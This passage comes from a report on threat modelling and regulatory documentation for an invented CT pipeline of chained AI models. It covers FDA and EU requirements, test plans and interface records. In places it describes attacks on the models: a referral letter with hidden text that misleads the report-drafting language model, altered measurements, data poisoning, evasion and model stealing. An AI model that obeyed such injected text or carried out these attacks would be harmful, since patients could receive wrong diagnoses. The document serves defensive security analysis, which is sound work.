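The estimate in step 3 answers an ordinary clinical question, so the hospital can measure it with the earlier test of deliberately altered drafts. If radiologists signed 10% of the altered drafts without correcting them, the team could start with an estimate of 0.10. The rate for the errors that are hardest to notice is safer to use than the average.

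Step 4 matters because a good security control can harm patients. If C accepts only signed measurements, an expired signing key would stop all scoring, much like the expired certificates mentioned earlier. The safety team therefore needs to plan for that outage.

Some security risks appear only in the security file, not in the safety file. FDA, in its 2016 guidance, doesn't count a leak of confidential information as patient harm, although it recommends protecting that information. The risk that someone steals earlier notes from D's host would therefore stay in the security file.

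### Ranking four paths through the CT pipeline

Exploitability and severity don't measure how many patients an attack could affect. FDA's 2026 guidance says manufacturers may need to assess a risk differently if it could harm many patients at once. Its example is a ward where all the bedside monitors restart together and there aren't enough staff to watch every patient.

The ratings below are illustrative and assume that the hospital has none of the extra defences discussed so far.

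| Order | Path | Exploitability | Worst severity | Patients affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Alter B's measurements inside the orchestrator | Medium: needs a stolen login and control of one server | Catastrophic | Everyone scanned while the attacker has access |
| 2 | Mislead D with a referral letter | High: needs an account at an outside clinic | Catastrophic | One for each letter |
| 3 | Plant a tampered version of B on its update server | Low: needs the maker's signing key or build system | Catastrophic | Patients at every hospital that installs it |
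| 4 | Block the connection to C | High: needs only enough traffic to overload it | Minor for an hour, serious or worse if reading lists grow for weeks | Everyone scanned during the outage |

The attack on the orchestrator ranks first because it is moderately easy and can affect many people. Someone could reasonably rank the letter first, since it requires the least access. B's maker would probably put the tampered update first, because it could harm patients at all its customers' hospitals. The ranking therefore needs a written reason and the name of the organisation that chose it.

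It is also useful to rate a component's exposure to attack separately from how much clinical work depends on it, as Patel, Kannathasan and colleagues (2026) do in *Clinical-Protocol-Aware Cyber Resilience for Connected Clinical Technologies Under AI-Enabled Adversarial Conditions*. In the CT pipeline, C is exposed because it runs over the internet, but a radiologist can judge a nodule without it. The archive may be less exposed, but without it the radiologist might have no images to read.

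The simulation behind this proposal is weaker evidence than it appears, because its result largely follows from how it defines impact and exposure. In a model of 100 invented components, increasing clinical dependency from 0.2 to 1.0 raised an index of clinical impact from 1.021 to 7.567, while technical exposure stayed the same. The impact formula multiplies by dependency, while the exposure formula leaves it out.

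The index also multiplies the score by how directly a component affects patients. The orchestrator has no direct contact with patients, so it could score close to zero even though every result passes through it. Patel and colleagues, most of whom work for the vendor MediTechSafe, acknowledge that their figures aren't calibrated to real hospitals. The team can use their distinction without the formula by asking what clinicians would do if each component were missing or wrong.

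### One path under three methods

STRIDE and attack trees are both ways of finding what an attacker could do. Systems-theoretic analysis, whose security version is called STPA-Sec, instead treats an accident as a failure of control. The team draws a control structure in which each level directs the one below it and receives information back. The team then looks for decisions that would be unsafe and asks why a person or software might make them.

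In the CT pipeline, the unsafe decision is a radiologist signing a report without follow-up for a patient with a suspicious nodule. The table applies all three methods to the altered measurement at interface 4.

| Method | Starting point | What it finds | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| STRIDE | A flow on the diagram | Someone could tamper with the diameter between B and C | How the attacker gets there, and what happens to the patient |
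| Attack tree | The missed cancer | A stolen login and control of the orchestrator are both necessary, at a total effort of 7 | Causes without an attacker, and branches nobody thought of |
| STPA-Sec | The decision to sign | The radiologist receives D's sentence but not B's original measurement, so nothing reveals the change | How much effort the attack takes |

STPA-Sec leads most directly to the design change suggested earlier, which is to show B's measurement beside the draft. It also covers the accidental case in which B outlines only the dense core of a nodule, because the radiologist then makes the same unsafe decision for a different reason. Its disadvantage is that modelling people and procedures as well as software takes more work. A hospital with limited time could use STRIDE at every crossing, draw trees for its two or three worst harms, and reserve STPA-Sec for decisions that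 depend heavily on a model's output.

### Evidence from recalls, adverse events and known flaws

*Systems-Theoretic and Data-Driven Security Analysis in ML-enabled Medical Devices* (Mitra, Hallajiyan and colleagues, June 2025) presents tools to automate parts of such an analysis. It also compiles public records of problems with machine-learning devices and the equipment connected to them.

| Record | Finding |
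|---|---|
| FDA device summaries | For over 65% of devices, the summary gave no security assessment method or an inadequate one |
| Adverse-event reports, 2015 to 2024 | More than 1,460 reports, of which about 92% involved malfunctions and 7.8% injuries |
| US government security alerts, 1999 to 2018 | 140 medical device records, with published attack code for 18 vulnerabilities |
| Manual review of 15 devices | 11 were open to false data injected through connected equipment |

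About 60.7% of the reported device problems involved poor or inaccurate inputs and readings, or false negative results. Poor image quality was the most common problem, with 421 reports. One recall covered 828 units of a CT scanner whose software could produce image artefacts or mislabel an image's orientation. An attacker at interface 1 could deliberately cause similar errors.

These figures are good evidence that bad data reaches medical devices in ordinary use. They don't show how often attackers are responsible, because Mitra and colleagues didn't investigate the root cause of each event. Calculating a failure rate from the reports would also require knowing how many times people used the devices. A manufacturer may have done security testing that its public summary omits.

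The team's method has three stages. An analyst first adapts a template of the control structure and uses questionnaires to identify the technologies in each connected device. Software then searches for known flaws, published attacks on similar models, recalls and adverse events. Finally, a language model combines this information into a sequence of attack steps, which an analyst has to review. One search tool found relevant attacks on machine-learning models for four of the five devices the team tried it on.

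For d-Nav, an insulin-dosing system, the final stage produced an attack path of nine steps. The attacker identifies the patient's home Wi-Fi network, exploits a known flaw in the router, intercepts glucose readings on their way to the cloud and replaces them with false ones. The model then predicts the wrong glucose level, and the patient receives too much insulin. The first weakness is in the router, which d-Nav's maker doesn't sell, so a review of the maker's own product could easily miss this path.

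However, nobody carried out the attack. The list also has the attacker calculate the false reading after inserting it, although the calculation would have to come first. The tool doesn't account for existing protections, so the analyst has to remove the paths they block. Its output seems most useful for adding new branches to a human-built attack tree.

### Observed techniques and inferred links to clinical AI

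Two public catalogues from MITRE can help a team judge which steps attackers already use. ATT&CK describes attacks on ordinary computer systems. It lists attackers' aims, called tactics, such as obtaining passwords, and the ways to achieve them, called techniques. ATLAS does the same for attacks on AI systems.

*A Decade of Healthcare Cyber Threats* (August 2026) collected 1,214 records, each linking a technique to one of 25 attacker groups, 14 malware families or 5 campaigns that had targeted healthcare. The records therefore aren't separate hospital incidents. A group that once attacked a hospital may have used some of its techniques only against other targets.

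The study then assigned the techniques to five parts of clinical AI that attackers could target, though only some of these links are based on observation. The five parts include health records and training data, the interface through which software sends requests to a model, and the supply of model files.

| Link | Basis | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers who target healthcare use 333 techniques | ATT&CK's records | Observed, though not necessarily in hospitals |
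| 33 ATT&CK techniques correspond to ATLAS techniques | Cross-references that MITRE publishes | Published by MITRE, but not evidence of attacks on clinical AI |
| The remaining techniques correspond to ATLAS tactics | Similarity of meaning, as judged in the study | Inferred |
| All 333 techniques belong to one or more of the five areas | The study's own assignment | Inferred |

The study concludes that the same attackers can reach clinical AI with the same techniques. This is plausible, since a stolen password works on an orchestrator as well as on a billing system. But the study presents no recorded attack on a clinical AI system, so its conclusion is a prediction.

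Some of the study's numbers should also be read with caution. It dates each technique by when ATT&CK first documented an associated attacker, so it may miss later use of old techniques. This could explain why it reports that techniques for gaining initial access fell from 9% of observed use to zero, when attackers must still have been breaking in. Its text and tables give different counts of the attackers using certain techniques.

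The most useful finding for the attack tree is that 12 of the 44 groups, malware families and campaigns use valid accounts, meaning real login details. MITRE publishes an ATLAS cross-reference for this technique. The finding is a reason to take the stolen-password step seriously, but the study provides no comparable evidence that anyone has altered a nodule measurement. Monitoring logins to the orchestrator could reveal the start of two branches of the tree, but it would not detect a misleading letter from a real clinic.

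### Testing boundaries and malformed inputs

An attack tree is a set of claims about which attacks would work, so the next step is to try them safely. FDA's 2026 guidance recommends penetration testing, along with tests of the security requirements, the controls for each threat and the product's vulnerabilities. The team can test the CT pipeline on a separate copy of the system, using old or synthetic scans.

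To test a boundary, the tester starts with the assumption the team recorded for it. At interface 4, a tester can send separate messages with one digit changed, the second of two nodules removed, or the patient's identifier swapped, and check whether C rejects each one. The tester should also compare network traffic with the diagram, because an unexpected connection may reveal a boundary crossing missing from the diagram.

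Malformed-input tests send data that breaks the rules. These include fuzz testing, in which software sends many random or slightly damaged inputs. Fuzz testing is good at exposing crashes but unlikely to produce a believable false nodule, so the team also needs test cases written for each interface.

| Interface | Test input | Acceptable response |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Archive to orchestrator | An image file cut off halfway | Reject the file and list the scan as not analysed |
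| 2. Orchestrator to A | A scan with no usable series | Report the rejection to staff |
| 3. A to B | A series that mixes two patients' images | Stop before measuring anything |
| 4. B to C | A diameter without a unit | Return no score and explain why |
| 5. C to D | A cancer risk of 140% | Stop the value before D writes a sentence about it |
| 6. Health record to D | A letter with hidden text | Produce a draft that still agrees with B and C |
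| 7. D to viewer | A draft with another patient's identifier | Refuse to show it as this patient's report |
| 8. Update servers to the models | An old version with a valid signature | Refuse to install it without approval |

A correct rejection isn't enough to pass if the orchestrator then treats the job as finished.

### Chained weaknesses and penetration tests

FDA includes vulnerability chaining in its list of tests because two minor flaws can be serious together. For example, the viewer might store a temporary access code in a readable log, and the orchestrator might accept that code from any machine. The first flaw looks like poor logging practice, and the second seems harmless while the code stays secret. Together, they let anyone who can read the log control the orchestrator.

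Fourteen crossings give 91 possible pairs, not counting multiple flaws at one crossing or chains of three. The attack tree reduces the work by showing which weaknesses lie on the same path. It can also leave out combinations nobody expected, so testers should try a few pairs from outside it.

In a penetration test, skilled people try to break in without following a fixed list. FDA wants the report to describe the testers' independence and expertise, and the test's scope, duration, methods and results. These details help readers judge how much evidence of security a clean result provides. Two days of testing on A and B would provide almost no evidence about C's cloud, and C's maker may not let the hospital's testers attack it.

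FDA also asks manufacturers to explain any decision to postpone a repair. In ordinary software testing, a team may leave a fault unfixed because it has little effect or rarely occurs. The same fault may need fixing after a security test if an attacker could use it to cause greater harm.

### Running the whole pipeline with one part wrong

The tests so far may show that every interface rejects malformed messages, but a false result can be well formed. The team can test for this by making one component return false results while the rest run normally. This test goes beyond those FDA lists by name.

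For example, the team could replace B with a test version that reports every large nodule as 4 millimetres, with a matching outline and a valid signature. C and D then process the false result, and a radiologist reviews the draft. The team records which person or component first detects the error, or whether it reaches the signed report. It repeats the test with A choosing the wrong series, C returning low scores, D leaving out a nodule and the orchestrator mixing up two patients.

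Suppose the team tries the false B on 60 scans and the pipeline, including the radiologist, catches the error every time. This is encouraging, but a pipeline that misses 5% of such errors would still pass all 60 trials about 4.6% of the time (0.95⁶⁰). The result also applies only to errors like those in the test. Radiologists who notice that a 14-millimetre nodule is wrongly labelled as 4 millimetres might not notice if it were labelled as 11, and an attacker could choose the smaller change.

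A passed test therefore shows that particular versions, with particular settings, withstood the testers' attempts. It gives stronger evidence about a fixed rule, such as refusing an unsigned message, than about a trained model's response to new inputs. FDA recommends repeating security tests at intervals that match the risk, for example once a year. For D, a year may be too long if its host updates the language model every few months.

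## What should the security architecture documents record for US review?

A manufacturer that wants to sell model C in the United States has to show FDA how the product deals with threats like these. FDA's guidance *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (3 February 2026) sets out most of what the agency recommends, though the law requires only some of it. The guidance covers threat models, risk assessments, tests and the security architecture, which describes the system's parts and every connection into and out of it.

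The February edition replaced one from June 2025 but changed little. FDA's new quality management rules took effect on 2 February, and Al-Faruque's *FDA reissues cybersecurity guidance to align with QMSR* (2026) reports that FDA replaced references to the old rules with references to the new ones. DLA Piper's *FDA issues revised cybersecurity premarket submission guidance* (2026) adds that FDA issued the February edition as Level 2 guidance, a category for minor changes and technical clarifications. A security file written for the June edition probably needs new cross-references more than new analysis.

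### What section 524B requires

Congress added section 524B to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act in December 2022, effective 29 March 2023. Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* explains that before then, FDA handled device cybersecurity through its existing powers and guidance. The section applies to most routes to market, including the 510(k), in which a manufacturer shows that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale.

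It covers "cyber devices", which include software, can connect to the internet, and have features that could be vulnerable to cybersecurity threats. FDA interprets the ability to connect broadly. A USB port is enough, even if an engineer only uses it briefly for servicing, because a device that can connect may one day do so, whether or not its maker intended it to. C clearly qualifies. A and B would probably qualify even if the hospital kept their server off the internet. For the orchestrator and D, the first question is whether each is a medical device at all, which depends on its intended use.

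| Subject | What section 524B requires | What FDA recommends in the guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws found after sale | A plan to monitor, identify and address them in a reasonable time, including coordinated disclosure | Name the staff responsible, the sources they monitor and the time needed to release a fix |
| Design | Processes that give reasonable assurance that the device and related systems are secure | A threat model, a security risk assessment, four architecture views and test reports |
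| Updates | Fixes on a justified regular cycle, and as soon as possible for critical flaws that could cause uncontrolled risks | Track the share of flaws fixed and how long each fix takes to reach devices in use |
| Components | An SBOM that covers commercial, open-source and off-the-shelf software | A machine-readable format, with each component's level of support and end-of-support date |

Coordinated disclosure is an agreed way for outsiders to report a flaw and for the manufacturer to announce it. For C, the two update speeds mean that an ageing library that no attacker can currently use to harm anyone can wait for the next regular release, while a flaw that lets a stranger change risk scores has to be fixed before then.

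The statute doesn't mention threat models or architecture views. FDA recommends them for demonstrating the "reasonable assurance" in the second row, but a manufacturer may use a different approach that satisfies the law. The quality management rules fall between the two columns. They incorporate ISO 13485, an international standard that requires manufacturers to document their design work and risk management. Manufacturers therefore need some of the paperwork anyway, although FDA doesn't judge compliance with those rules when it decides whether a 510(k) product is substantially equivalent.

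The guidance also matters in practice, even though it is non-binding. In FDA's example, alarm software for a central nursing station lacks the encryption needed to protect against a recently discovered threat. Reviewers may ask for more performance data, and if the data is inadequate, FDA would likely find the product not substantially equivalent, which would block that route to market. Failing to meet the statute's requirements on design and updates is itself a prohibited act. *FDA Cyber Guidance Sets Priorities for Medical Device Companies* (2026), a legal commentary from Bloomberg Government, therefore advises companies to check their practices against the guidance.

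### The four views, filled in for the CT pipeline

An architecture view is a diagram with explanatory text that shows one security aspect of a medical device system. FDA defines that system as the device plus the hospital networks, other devices and update servers it connects to, so the views from C's maker must also cover what lies outside its own cloud. Each of the CT pipeline's manufacturers would file its own set of views. Most of what follows is written from the perspective of C's maker.

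The **global system view** shows the whole system with all its internal and external connections. C's maker would draw its scoring servers, the store of finished jobs, its update server and the support engineers' login. It would also draw the orchestrator, B as the source of the measurements, A as the source of B's series, and D and the viewer as the destinations of the scores. If the maker knows very little about A, it is better to draw A with a note saying so than to leave it out. If the diagram becomes unreadable, FDA accepts a simpler one with the details of each flow in other views.

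**Multi-patient harm view.** Here the manufacturer explains how the system prevents or responds to attacks that could hurt many people at once. C has at least three such routes:

- One set of weights serves every hospital, so a tampered set would produce false scores everywhere.
- An intruder in one hospital's orchestrator could alter the measurements of everyone scanned there.
- An outage of C's cloud would remove the risk score from every report at every customer.

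The second route resembles a risk FDA warns about, that an attacker could make a function that isn't a medical device perform the work of one. The orchestrator only carries measurements, but an intruder who rewrites them has in effect replaced B.

This view should also cover keys. FDA recommends a design in which fully compromising one device doesn't reveal the keys of others, and it advises against building keys from serial numbers, which patients or recall notices may disclose. Giving each copy of B its own signing key limits the damage to one hospital, whereas an attacker who extracted a shared key from one hospital's server could sign false measurements for all the others.

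**Updatability and patchability view.** FDA wants the manufacturer to describe the entire update path, and notes that it will often cross technology the manufacturer doesn't control. B illustrates this better than C because its updates travel further. B's path starts where the maker builds and signs a release, then goes to the update server, through the hospital's network and firewall, and on to the server that runs A and B.

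The text with the diagram should explain what happens if the connection drops halfway through an update. A sensible design keeps the old version running until the new one has fully arrived and its signature has been verified. The signed part should include the version number, so that nobody can relabel an old release as a new one. The view should also show how B's maker learns which hospitals have installed a fix, because the maker needs this to measure how long fixes take to reach patients.

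**Security use case views** cover each function through which an attack could affect safety or effectiveness. FDA wants them to include operating states, such as power-on and standby, as well as the system's clinical work. A team that diagrams only normal operation can easily miss an attack that works during a restart.

| Use case for C | State | What the view traces |
|---|---|---|
| Score a nodule | Normal operation | B's message through the orchestrator to C, and the score's way back |
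| Restart after an outage | Power-on | How C checks its weights and settings before it accepts the first job |
| Switch to a new version | Transition | Which version scores the jobs already waiting |
| Refuse a job | Fault | How the orchestrator learns that no score is coming |
| Let a support engineer log in | Maintenance | What the engineer can read or change, and what the log records |

### What to record for every path

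The views need detail to be useful. The second appendix of FDA's guidance lists 19 kinds of information as examples to consider for each communication path between two assets. They can be summarized as five questions.

The security architecture documents should list the interfaces, including unused ones, and state whether each path carries data, code or commands. They should give the protocol, its version and the port for each path.

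The documents should record who or what can act on the system, including user roles, access rights and how the system manages identities. They should also list every function an asset has, even those that are switched off, and give some assurance that nobody can switch on the disabled ones and misuse them.

The manufacturer describes the authentication, the encryption, the rules for each session, the default settings and the protection at each handoff. It also states how each password or key is created, where the system stores it and how it reaches both ends of the connection. A manufacturer that invents or modifies its own encryption method should add a detailed analysis by cryptography experts, which is a good reason to use a standard method.

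*What happens when something goes wrong?* FDA's example is a connection that ends in the middle of a transfer.

Each element of the diagram should link to the related hazards, controls and tests, to the SBOM, and to the evidence for any security claim or assumption.

A record that answers all five can still describe a system that securely delivers a wrong measurement. None of the 19 items is specific to trained models, and none covers what a diameter means, how uncertain it is, which version of the model produced it or whether the receiver's maker tested such an input. The appendix on security controls recommends checking that incoming data falls within safe limits, but a value that is safe for the software can still fall outside what the model's maker tested.

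### A complete record for interface 4

The record below, like the pipeline, is invented. It belongs to C's maker and assumes that B's maker has cooperated. DICOMweb is the version of DICOM's exchange protocol that runs over ordinary web connections, and TLS is the standard encryption for those connections. The last column shows whether a field comes from FDA's list or was added for trained models.

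| Field | Entry for interface 4 | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Path | From B on the hospital's server to the orchestrator, then over the internet to C | Guidance |
| What passes | Data: nodule outlines, diameters, image regions and the number of nodules. Command: score this examination. No code | Guidance |
| Protocol | DICOMweb over TLS 1.3, port 443, on both legs | Guidance |
| Functions not in use | C can also read an older message format. C's maker has disabled it, and customers can't enable it | Guidance |
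| Access and roles | The orchestrator can submit jobs and read results for its own hospital only. C's support engineers can read logs but can't edit scores | Guidance |
| Authentication | Both machines present certificates on each leg. B also signs every message, and C verifies the signature | Guidance |
| Keys | Each copy of B has its own signing key in a protected chip. B's maker sends the matching public key directly to C's maker and replaces the pair every year | Guidance |
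| Sessions | One job per session, with an unpredictable session number and a limit of five minutes | Guidance |
| Handoff protection | The orchestrator decrypts the message and encrypts it again. B's signature covers the whole message, including the examination code, the nodule count and a nonce | Guidance |
| Behaviour on failure | C discards an incomplete or rejected message and returns a reason instead of a score. After two more attempts, the orchestrator marks the score unavailable and sends the scan to the normal reading list | Guidance |
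| Default settings | Certificate and signature checks are on, and the hospital can't turn them off | Guidance |
| Assumptions | An attacker may control the network and the orchestrator. B's signing key is secret. A radiologist looks at every scan | Guidance |
| SBOM entries | C-014, image parser; C-022, TLS library; C-031, signature library. B's maker lists the signing software in its own SBOM | Guidance |
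| Model versions | C 3.0 accepts measurements only from B 4.2, on series that A 2.1 selected | Added |
| Definition and unit | Longest diameter on a single slice, in millimetres | Added |
| Valid range | 4 to 30 millimetres, the sizes that C's maker tested. Outside it, C returns no score | Partly guidance, which recommends range checks as a control |
| Tested conditions | Slices up to 1.5 millimetres thick, with outlines drawn by B | Added |
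| Uncertainty | B sends a margin of error with each diameter. C scores both ends and flags the case if the follow-up would differ | Added |
| Agreement between fields | C recalculates the diameter from the outline and refuses the job if the two differ by more than 1 millimetre | Added |

The message identifies the patient only by an examination code, because the orchestrator would break B's signature if it removed the name later. The valid range stops at 30 millimetres, but a growth larger than that is often more worrying than a small one. The viewer therefore has to display something like "too large for C to score", because a blank field could look like good news.

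Two of the fields also contradict each other. The assumptions allow for an attacker who controls the orchestrator, but the behaviour on failure relies on the orchestrator to report a missing score. Such an attacker could discard B's message without reporting it. C's maker can't fix this alone, but the hospital's check for dropped cases, described earlier, would detect the missing score, so the record should name that check as something C depends on.

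The second half of the record links each threat to a harm, a control and a test.

| Threat | Possible harm | Control | Test | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Someone changes a diameter inside the orchestrator | Low score and late diagnosis | B's signature | Change one digit and resend | An attacker who holds B's key |
| Someone deletes one of two nodules | A cancer goes unscored | Signed nodule count | Delete a nodule and resend | B may have missed it in the first place |
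| Someone resends last year's message | C scores an old, smaller nodule | Nonce and signed examination code | Send the same message twice | C could lose its list of used nonces in a crash |
| A crafted outline attacks C's parser | False scores at every hospital | Parser runs without credentials | Fuzz testing | Flaws that the testing didn't reach |
| Someone floods C with jobs | Scores arrive late or not at all | Separate limit for each hospital | Overload a test copy | A large enough flood still causes delay |
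| B signs a wrong measurement | Low score and late diagnosis | None at this interface | Run the chain with a false B | The radiologist has to notice |

The last row is the most useful, even though its control is missing. It shows the hospital that a risk has passed to the radiologist and gives C's maker a reason to consider an independent measurement.

C's maker can't fill in every field alone. It can't know how B stores its key unless B's maker explains it, and the two companies have no contract. Where an answer is missing, C's maker should record "unknown" and assess the resulting risk as if the protection didn't exist.

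### What reaches the hospital

The hospital needs much of the same information, but the submission goes to FDA. FDA deals with this through labelling, which includes manuals and other material that comes with the product. It suggests that labelling give users an up-to-date SBOM, a list of network ports with their purpose and direction, and diagrams detailed enough to set up the recommended controls. It also suggests describing the log files, how to restore a trusted configuration, and when support will end.

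For C, this would let the hospital's IT staff block every connection except the one that interface 4 needs. They wouldn't learn from it which version of B the scoring model accepts, because FDA's list of labelling examples doesn't include that. C's maker could add the model fields from the record to the manual with almost no extra work.

FDA allows a manufacturer to transfer a risk to the user only when the manufacturer knows and has assessed the relevant information and has communicated it properly. It recommends testing whether the intended users can carry out the tasks this gives them, such as a radiologist checking the measurement. An instruction in a manual is weak evidence that busy radiologists do this, so C's maker would do better to observe some of them using the finished system.

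### What the 2025 draft adds for AI

The February guidance applies to devices with AI but contains little about how models differ from other software. FDA's draft *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (January 2025) covers some of those differences.

When a device uses several models, FDA considers it particularly helpful to include a diagram of how their outputs combine to create the device's output. For the product made of A and B, the diagram would show A accepting or rejecting each series, the accepted series going to B, and B producing outlines and measurements. It should also show the case where A rejects every series and B never runs.

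The suggestion covers only the "device", so the maker of A and B would have no reason under the draft to include C or D, which other companies sell. Nobody would have to draw a diagram of the whole chain behind the report a radiologist signs. As a partial exception, under the draft manufacturers would describe any quality-control algorithm applied to the model's input, including a third party's. If C's maker relies on A to keep poor images from reaching C, it arguably has a reason to describe A in C's file.

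The draft also asks manufacturers for facts that would improve the record for interface 4: how they chose thresholds, how they processed inputs and outputs, where any pretrained model and its data came from, and any difference between the tested and released versions. The description should be detailed enough for a competent AI practitioner to build an equivalent model. Companies may accept giving a regulator that much detail, but they are unlikely to give it to the maker of the next model in the chain.

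The draft's section on cybersecurity lists seven AI risks that attackers could cause or worsen.

| Risk in the draft | How it could arise in the CT pipeline |
|---|---|
| Data poisoning | False labels in the scans used to train B |
| Model inversion or stealing | Repeated queries that reveal details of C or allow a copy of it |
| Model evasion | A CT altered so that B misses a nodule |
| Data leakage | Theft of patients' notes from D's host |
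| Overfitting | Tampering that ties B too closely to certain scans, so that slightly changed ones mislead it |
| Model bias | Manipulated training data that makes C underrate cancer risk in one group |
| Performance drift | Inputs that shift gradually until B becomes less accurate |

This list is a helpful starting point, but it mixes attacks, such as poisoning and evasion, with conditions that often develop without an attacker, such as bias, overfitting and drift. One poisoned data set could belong in three rows. The list also omits the main threat to D, prompt injection. FDA says the list is not exhaustive, so D's host should add prompt injection.

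The suggested controls vary in the same way. For evasion, FDA proposes strict input checks and adversarial training, which means training the model on attacked examples. It warns that this may reduce ordinary accuracy and asks manufacturers to explain how they handled the trade-off. For forged data, it proposes data authentication and continuous monitoring, which fit the problem. It also proposes hidden watermarks in the model, which can help prove who owns a stolen copy of C but do not stop someone from sending C a false diameter.

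FDA also recommends at least malformed-input and penetration tests, with an explanation of why they suit the model's risks, and one or more security use case views that cover AI. It doesn't prescribe a form for these views. For D, a good view would follow the referral letter's text into the health record, through the step that labels it as outside material, and into D's draft. It would then show the software comparing the draft with B's and C's original values, and what the radiologist sees if the draft differs from them. For B, a good view would follow an altered scan from the archive to the signed measurement. In both cases the data passes every login check, so a view limited to authentication would not show the problem.

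The document is still a draft. FDA put the final version on its lower-priority list for the 2026 fiscal year. On 2 October, Taylor (2026) reported in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that FDA had moved it to the top priorities for the following 12 months. No final version appears to have come out by early December. Manufacturers can use the draft's suggestions now, but the wording may change. Its cross-references are also out of date because they point to the 2023 edition of the cybersecurity guidance.

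There may eventually be more specific guidance for D. Taylor also reports that FDA's new priorities include drafting guidance on generative AI. FDA (2026) had already asked for comments, in its August discussion paper, on how to assess the risks of such devices, evaluate them before sale and monitor them afterwards.

For further structure, a manufacturer may want to consult the newer AAMI CR515:2025 as well as TIR57 and SW96, the two AAMI documents on security risk described earlier. Before citing any of them in a submission, it should look up the current entry in FDA's public database of recognised standards. If FDA recognises a standard, a manufacturer can declare that it conforms to it instead of arguing each point from first principles, and FDA recommends attaching supporting documents to the declaration. The manufacturer still needs the test to show that C rejects an altered measurement,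 because a declaration about how it manages risk doesn't show this.

### Do the records become paperwork?

Recording nineteen kinds of information for each of fourteen crossings makes 266 entries for the CT pipeline, not counting the fields for models. A sceptical engineer might say that a consultant will fill them in just before submission, a reviewer will read a fraction of them, and the design won't change. The objection has some force, because most of the fields are for descriptions, and it's possible to describe a bad design accurately.

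FDA scales the documents to the device's cybersecurity risk. A simple thermometer with no connections needs only a limited architecture and few controls, while one that helps control a treatment or joins a network needs more. A product whose software could do great harm may still have a small cybersecurity risk because of its design, and the reverse can also be true. For devices in clinical trials, FDA asks for a smaller set of documents that includes the SBOM, the first three views, and use case views only for functions with safety risks. It also wants the patient's consent form to mention cybersecurity risks.

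Scaling documentation to cybersecurity risk helps the maker of a thermometer much more than it helps anyone in the CT pipeline. FDA expects products with networks and cloud services to need many use case views, and perhaps several views of multi-patient harm and of updates. C has both networks and cloud services, so its maker can expect to submit extensive documentation.

FDA doesn't want a manufacturer to copy material from the risk management file into a new document, so a reference is enough. If the threat model already contains a view, the manufacturer needn't draw it again. Two use cases that share the same security assessment can also share a diagram. For instance, a request to score a nodule and a request for a job's status might use the same connection, certificates and session rules. The manufacturer can then describe their security once, even though their clinical risks differ,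 because a false diameter can delay a diagnosis while a false status is a nuisance.

Traceability is the best answer to the charge of box-ticking. FDA wants links from the threat model through the risk assessment and the SBOM to the tests. These links make gaps easy to see, such as the threat in the record that has no control. They also help after the product is on sale. When somebody publishes a flaw in the image parser, C's maker can look up C-014, find interface 4 in minutes, and see that an attack there could affect every hospital. The file quickly loses this value if nobody updates it, and FDA recommends maintaining it for as long as the product is in use.

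Complete links don't guarantee good content, though. A file could link "altered diameter" to "range check" and to a passed test in which C rejected 400 millimetres. The links would be complete, but a change from 14 to 4 millimetres would still pass the check. FDA says its table of recommended documents isn't meant to be merely a checklist, but that statement relies on manufacturers' good sense and wouldn't prevent this failure.

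A better safeguard is FDA's own standard for the diagrams, under which engineers and reviewers should be able to follow data, code and commands easily from any asset to any other. A manufacturer can test this in an afternoon by giving the file to an engineer who didn't work on the product and asking where someone could change 14 millimetres to 4, and what would stop them. If the engineer can't answer from the file, it needs more work, even if every field is filled in.

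## What do the European Union and international bodies ask for?

If C's maker also wants to sell in the European Union, it has to satisfy two laws. The Medical Device Regulation (MDR) already applies. The AI Act, adopted in 2024, adds duties for AI systems that it classes as high-risk, and these will apply to medical devices from 2 August 2028.

Both laws will probably cover A, B and C. Under the MDR, software that provides information for a diagnosis generally needs approval from a notified body, an organisation designated by a national authority to assess products. Most AI devices that need a notified body also count as high-risk under the AI Act, according to OpenRegulatory's *MDCG 2025-6* (2026), a guide to how the two laws overlap. As in the United States, the status of D and the orchestrator depends on their intended purpose.

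### What the MDR requires where devices connect

Annex I of the MDR contains the safety and performance requirements. Several of them apply directly to interface 4.

| Section | Duty | Consequence for C at interface 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 14.1 | A device intended for use with other equipment must be safe in the whole combination, including the connection | Show that C is safe with B as its source and the orchestrator in between |
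| 14.2(d) | Reduce the risks of bad interactions between software and its IT environment | Plan for an orchestrator that drops or delays messages |
| 14.5 | Make operation with other products reliable and safe | Make sure B and C mean the same thing by "diameter" |
| 17.2 | Develop software to the state of the art, including information security | Maintain the threat model and tests |
| 17.4 | Set minimum requirements for hardware, networks and IT security | Tell the hospital what protection C needs around it |
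| 18.8 | Protect against unauthorised access that could stop the device working as intended | Verify who sent each measurement |
| 23.4(q) | Identify the devices it can safely be combined with, and any restrictions | Name the versions of B that C accepts |

Section 14.1 is especially useful for a chain of models because it covers the combination as well as each product, but it applies only to combinations that the manufacturer intends. If C's maker names B as a source of measurements, the maker has to show that the two work safely together. If it instead said that C accepts measurements from any "compatible" detector, it would have to define compatibility and justify the definition. Neither choice would require the maker to examine how D describes the score.

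### The cybersecurity guidance

The Medical Device Coordination Group (MDCG), which represents the EU's member states, explains these duties in its legally non-binding *Guidance on Cybersecurity for medical devices* (2019). The guidance covers threat modelling but doesn't prescribe a set of diagrams like FDA's four architecture views.

Its closest equivalent is a matrix of network data streams. For a networked device, MDCG wants the documentation to list every stream with its protocol, origin, destination and addressing. If an outside company hosts part of the system, the documentation should also state what data it stores, where and how, and what protects the data. C's maker could produce most of the matrix from the record for interface 4, but would have to add the details of its cloud storage.

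The guidance also says that manufacturers should design a device to depend as little as possible on the hospital's security, and must state any assumptions about the device's surroundings in the instructions for use. For complex systems that connect several devices, it suggests dividing the network into segments, checking software integrity and authenticating devices, so that an attack on one part doesn't spread to the rest.

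One of its examples is close to interface 1. Plugging an unsecured memory stick into a medical IT system may be reasonably foreseeable misuse, while loading X-ray images from a CD may be intended use. The maker of A and B therefore can't dismiss a malicious disc from another clinic as something users shouldn't have inserted.

The EU and US approaches differ more on how to rate a risk. The MDR defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity, whereas FDA asks manufacturers to assess exploitability. Setting the probability of the attack to one, as described earlier for the safety file, can reconcile the two. MDCG accepts scoring systems such as CVSS as support for a likelihood estimate, so manufacturers could probably use the same assessment in both files.

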